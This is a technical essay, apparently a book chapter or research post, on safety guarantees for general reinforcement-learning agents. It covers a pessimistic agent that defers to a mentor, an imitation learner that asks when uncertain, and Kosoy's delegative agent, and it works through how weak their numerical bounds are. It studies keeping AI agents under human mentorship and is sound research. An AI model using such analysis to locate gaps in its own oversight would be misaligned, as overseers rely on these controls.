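For weakly asymptotically optimal agents, the theorem covers only events whose opportunities make up a lasting share of all steps. Cohen and colleagues include Thompson sampling among these agents, but Leike and colleagues proved only that it is asymptotically optimal in mean and left open whether it is weakly asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues also state separately that BayesExp, Inq and Thompson sampling all try everything in this sense, even if the environment contains a heaven.

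The theorem gives no time by which the destruction must occur, so it does not show that an early deployer will see it. It also depends on the agent not ruling out any computable environment in advance. AIXI avoids the conclusion because it stops exploring once the risk looks too high, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable.

Their remedy is an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor choose the action. In the limit, its value at least matches the mentor's, and it stops asking for help. Two related agents, by contrast, have guarantees that begin at the first step.

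### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent considers only the most probable environments, taking just enough of them for their combined current weight to exceed a fraction β of the total. It then chooses the policy whose worst value among these environments is highest. Suppose three environments have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and β is 0.85. The agent considers the first two. If one policy has value 0.9 in the first and 0 in the second, and another has value 0.5 in both, the agent chooses the second policy, because its worst value is 0.5 rather than 0.

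A pessimistic agent tends to avoid anything new, so a mentor does the exploring. At each step the agent samples an environment and a model of the mentor according to its current weights, and calculates how much reward the mentor would earn in that environment. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor acts. The mentor also acts whenever every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

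The guarantee concerns events that have never happened before. Let E be such an event, for instance the agent's first deletion of a backup. For the agent's whole lifetime, the probability that the agent itself causes E for the first time is at most

(1 − β) / (c_E · w_μ).

The constant c_E comes from an environment μ_E that is identical to the true environment μ until E happens and gives zero reward from then on. Its prior weight is c_E · w_μ. Observations can't distinguish μ_E from μ before E happens, so the ratio of their weights stays at c_E. If the weight of μ_E is above 1 − β, the agent has to take μ_E into account, which gives any action that causes E a worst-case value of zero. The agent then prefers another action or asks the mentor. The dogmatic prior uses the same kind of environment to keep an agent following a bad policy, whereas here the loss of reward follows any event that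 has not yet happened.

The weight of μ can fall through bad luck, but the chance that it ever falls to 1/k of its starting value is at most 1/k, which gives the bound. Because the proof requires only that this weight stay high enough, one choice of β protects simultaneously against all events with the same c_E or a larger one.

Suppose w_μ is 2^-20 and the description of E adds 10 bits, so that c_E · w_μ is 2^-30. For a 99% guarantee, 1 − β must be at most 9.3 · 10^-12, so the agent has to consider environments that together hold all but about a hundred-billionth of the weight. Even β = 0.999999 gives no guarantee, because the formula's upper limit on the probability is then 1,074, and no probability can exceed 1.

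A sufficiently high β requires time with the mentor. At first, the agent has to take seriously many environments in which any given action leads to ruin, so it will often find that every policy has a worst-case value of zero and ask the mentor instead. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of asking goes to zero and that the agent's value at least reaches the mentor's, but both results hold only in the limit. They also assume that the true rewards never fall below some positive minimum, because otherwise low rewards could keep the agent asking forever.

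The protection ends with the first occurrence. If the mentor deletes a backup once, the theorem no longer prevents the agent from doing so.

### An imitator that asks when in doubt

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) removes rewards. Its agent only tries to act as the mentor would, in an environment that never restarts. The agent has a prior over the mentor's possible policies, and w_m is the prior weight of the true policy.

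At each step, the imitator ranks the policies by current weight. It keeps a policy if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that policy and all those above it. It then takes each action with the lowest probability that any kept policy assigns to it, and asks the mentor with the remaining probability. For example, if it keeps two policies, one that goes left with probability 0.7 and right with 0.3, and another that gives both 0.5, the imitator goes left with probability 0.5, goes right with 0.3 and asks with 0.2.

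With probability at least 1 − α/w_m, the imitator keeps the true policy in its set of candidates for its whole lifetime. While it does, it is never more likely than the mentor to take a given action on its own, so it never does anything the mentor would certainly not do. This holds from the first step.

The number of questions has a much weaker bound. If θ_t is the probability of asking at step t and A is the number of actions, then

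Σ_t E[θ_t³] ≤ A · α^-3 · (24/w_m + 12).

For w_m = 2^-20 and a 99% guarantee, α must be about 9.5 · 10^-9. With two actions, the bound is then about 5.8 · 10^31. An imitator that acted once a second could ask at every step for far longer than the age of the universe without violating it. Because α has to shrink along with w_m, the bound grows like the fourth power of 1/w_m, so lowering w_m to 2^-30 multiplies it by about a trillion. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence disappointing and do not know whether better analysis could improve it.

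They also bound the probability of any bad event under the imitator in terms of P, the event's probability under the mentor. They assume that the environment responds to an action in the same way whether the imitator or the mentor chose it. Their bound is useful for the rarest events in the long run, but with the numbers above and a run of 1,000 steps, it is informative only if P has more than a trillion zeros after the decimal point.

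A simpler argument gives a tighter bound for short runs. At each step, the imitator's own choices and the mentor's answers together give any action at most 1 + θ_t times its probability under the mentor, and so at most twice. Over 20 steps, a bad event is therefore at most about a million times more likely than under the mentor. If its chance under the mentor is one in a trillion, its chance under the imitator is at most about one in a million, plus the 1% chance that the true policy drops out.

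In a simulation, the imitator asked the mentor far less often than the bound allows. The mentor works for a travel agency and chooses restaurant features for three fussy clients, who leave if the choices do not match their tastes. The imitator starts with about half a million possible mentor policies and uses α = 10^-14. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked about 487 times on average, or for about 4% of the recommendations, and no client left. If the policies start with equal weights, the theorem's limit on the number of queries is about 2 · 10^50.

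### Delegating the doubtful steps

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a finite regret bound that counts the full loss from traps, but in a narrower setting. The agent assigns prior weight 1/N to each of N hypotheses, and each hypothesis describes both the mentor and a Markov decision process with finitely many states.

In every state, the mentor must never take an action that lowers the best long-run value, and it must take a long-run optimal action with at least some fixed minimum probability. As in Thompson sampling, the agent draws a hypothesis and for a while follows the best policy under it. The agent takes an action itself only if the mentor might take that action under every hypothesis the agent still considers. Otherwise, it delegates the step to the mentor. It also discards hypotheses whose weight falls below a threshold.

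If a mentor knows the 20-digit code from the earlier example, the agent can reach heaven safely by delegating 20 steps to the mentor.

Kosoy's general bound is far weaker. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, the regret, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is at most of order

N^(3/2) · (1 − γ)^(1/4).

For N = 2^20, this regret bound is below 1 only if the horizon 1/(1 − γ) exceeds 2^120 steps, or about 10^36. Averaging over the hypotheses lowers the power of N to 1/2, so a horizon of about 10^12 steps is enough. If the horizon grows 10,000-fold, the regret bound falls to a tenth, while the bound on the number of delegated steps rises only tenfold. The designer has to fix the horizon in advance because the agent's settings depend on it.

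The table repeats the calculations for a prior weight of 2^-30. The pessimist's row assumes that the event adds 10 bits.

| Agent | Quantity | Weight 2^-20 | Weight 2^-30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist, deterministic list | most steps with a shortfall above 0.01 | 4.8 · 10^8 | 4.9 · 10^11 |
| Pessimist | largest 1 − β for a 99% guarantee | 9.3 · 10^-12 | 9.1 · 10^-15 |
| Imitator, two actions | limit on the sum of cubed asking probabilities | 5.8 · 10^31 | 6.4 · 10^43 |
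| Delegating agent | horizon at which the worst-case bound falls below 1 | 1.3 · 10^36 | 1.5 · 10^54 |

The guarantee for the more recent *Golden Handcuffs* agent also depends on the prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that agents that model themselves as part of the world converge to behaviour that is nearly optimal by their own beliefs, if their priors include the truth. This result holds in the limit, and those beliefs can still be wrong about actions that no agent tries.

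### How much the mentor and the threshold have to carry

One can object that these results only move the problem to the mentor. If the mentor is incompetent, the imitator copies the incompetence, and Kosoy's theorem doesn't apply. The pessimist's theorem holds however unskilled the mentor is, but it doesn't rule out disasters that the mentor causes.

The objection is correct, but a mentor has an easier task than a supervisor who approves or vetoes an agent's plans. The supervisor has to recognise dangerous plans, including ones too complicated for a person to follow. A mentor who only acts does not have to recognise them. Cohen and Hutter note that people may avoid many dangerous sequences of actions because these are too complex to carry out by accident. A surgeon, for example, can be a safe mentor for an operation without being able to list everything that could go wrong.

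Setting the threshold is the harder problem because it depends on weights the designer doesn't know. The imitator's guarantee requires α to be well below w_m, and the pessimist's requires 1 − β to be well below c_E · w_μ. Data can never put an upper limit on the complexity of μ. Cohen and colleagues give no general guidance in the imitation paper on estimating w_m. They also assume that the true policy is on the list, which they consider unrealistic in many applications. If the shortest program for the mentor's policy takes one kilobyte, α has to be below 2^-8192, and the bound on questions has nearly 10,000 digits. Changing the reference machine can also shrink w_m. With a 124-bit interpreter, w_m can fall by a factor of 2^124, which multiplies the bound on questions by about 10^149.

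A threshold that is too high voids the guarantee without warning, so a designer can choose one that is almost certainly low enough. The only drawback is that the agent asks the mentor more questions, and how many more depends on how the hypotheses differ. If each answer halves the weight of the wrong policies relative to the true one, their weight falls below 10^-14 after about 47 answers, so a much lower threshold adds only a few more questions. The travel agency is close to this case.

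Both papers also suggest letting the mentor act alone for the first N steps and treating the resulting weights as the new prior. Twenty observations that each rule out half of the remaining weight would raise a weight of 2^-20 to nearly 1. But if only one hypothesis differs from the truth at each step, as in OnlyOne, the same rise can take a million steps. If the true environment changes only after the mentor has left, the early steps may not raise its weight at all.
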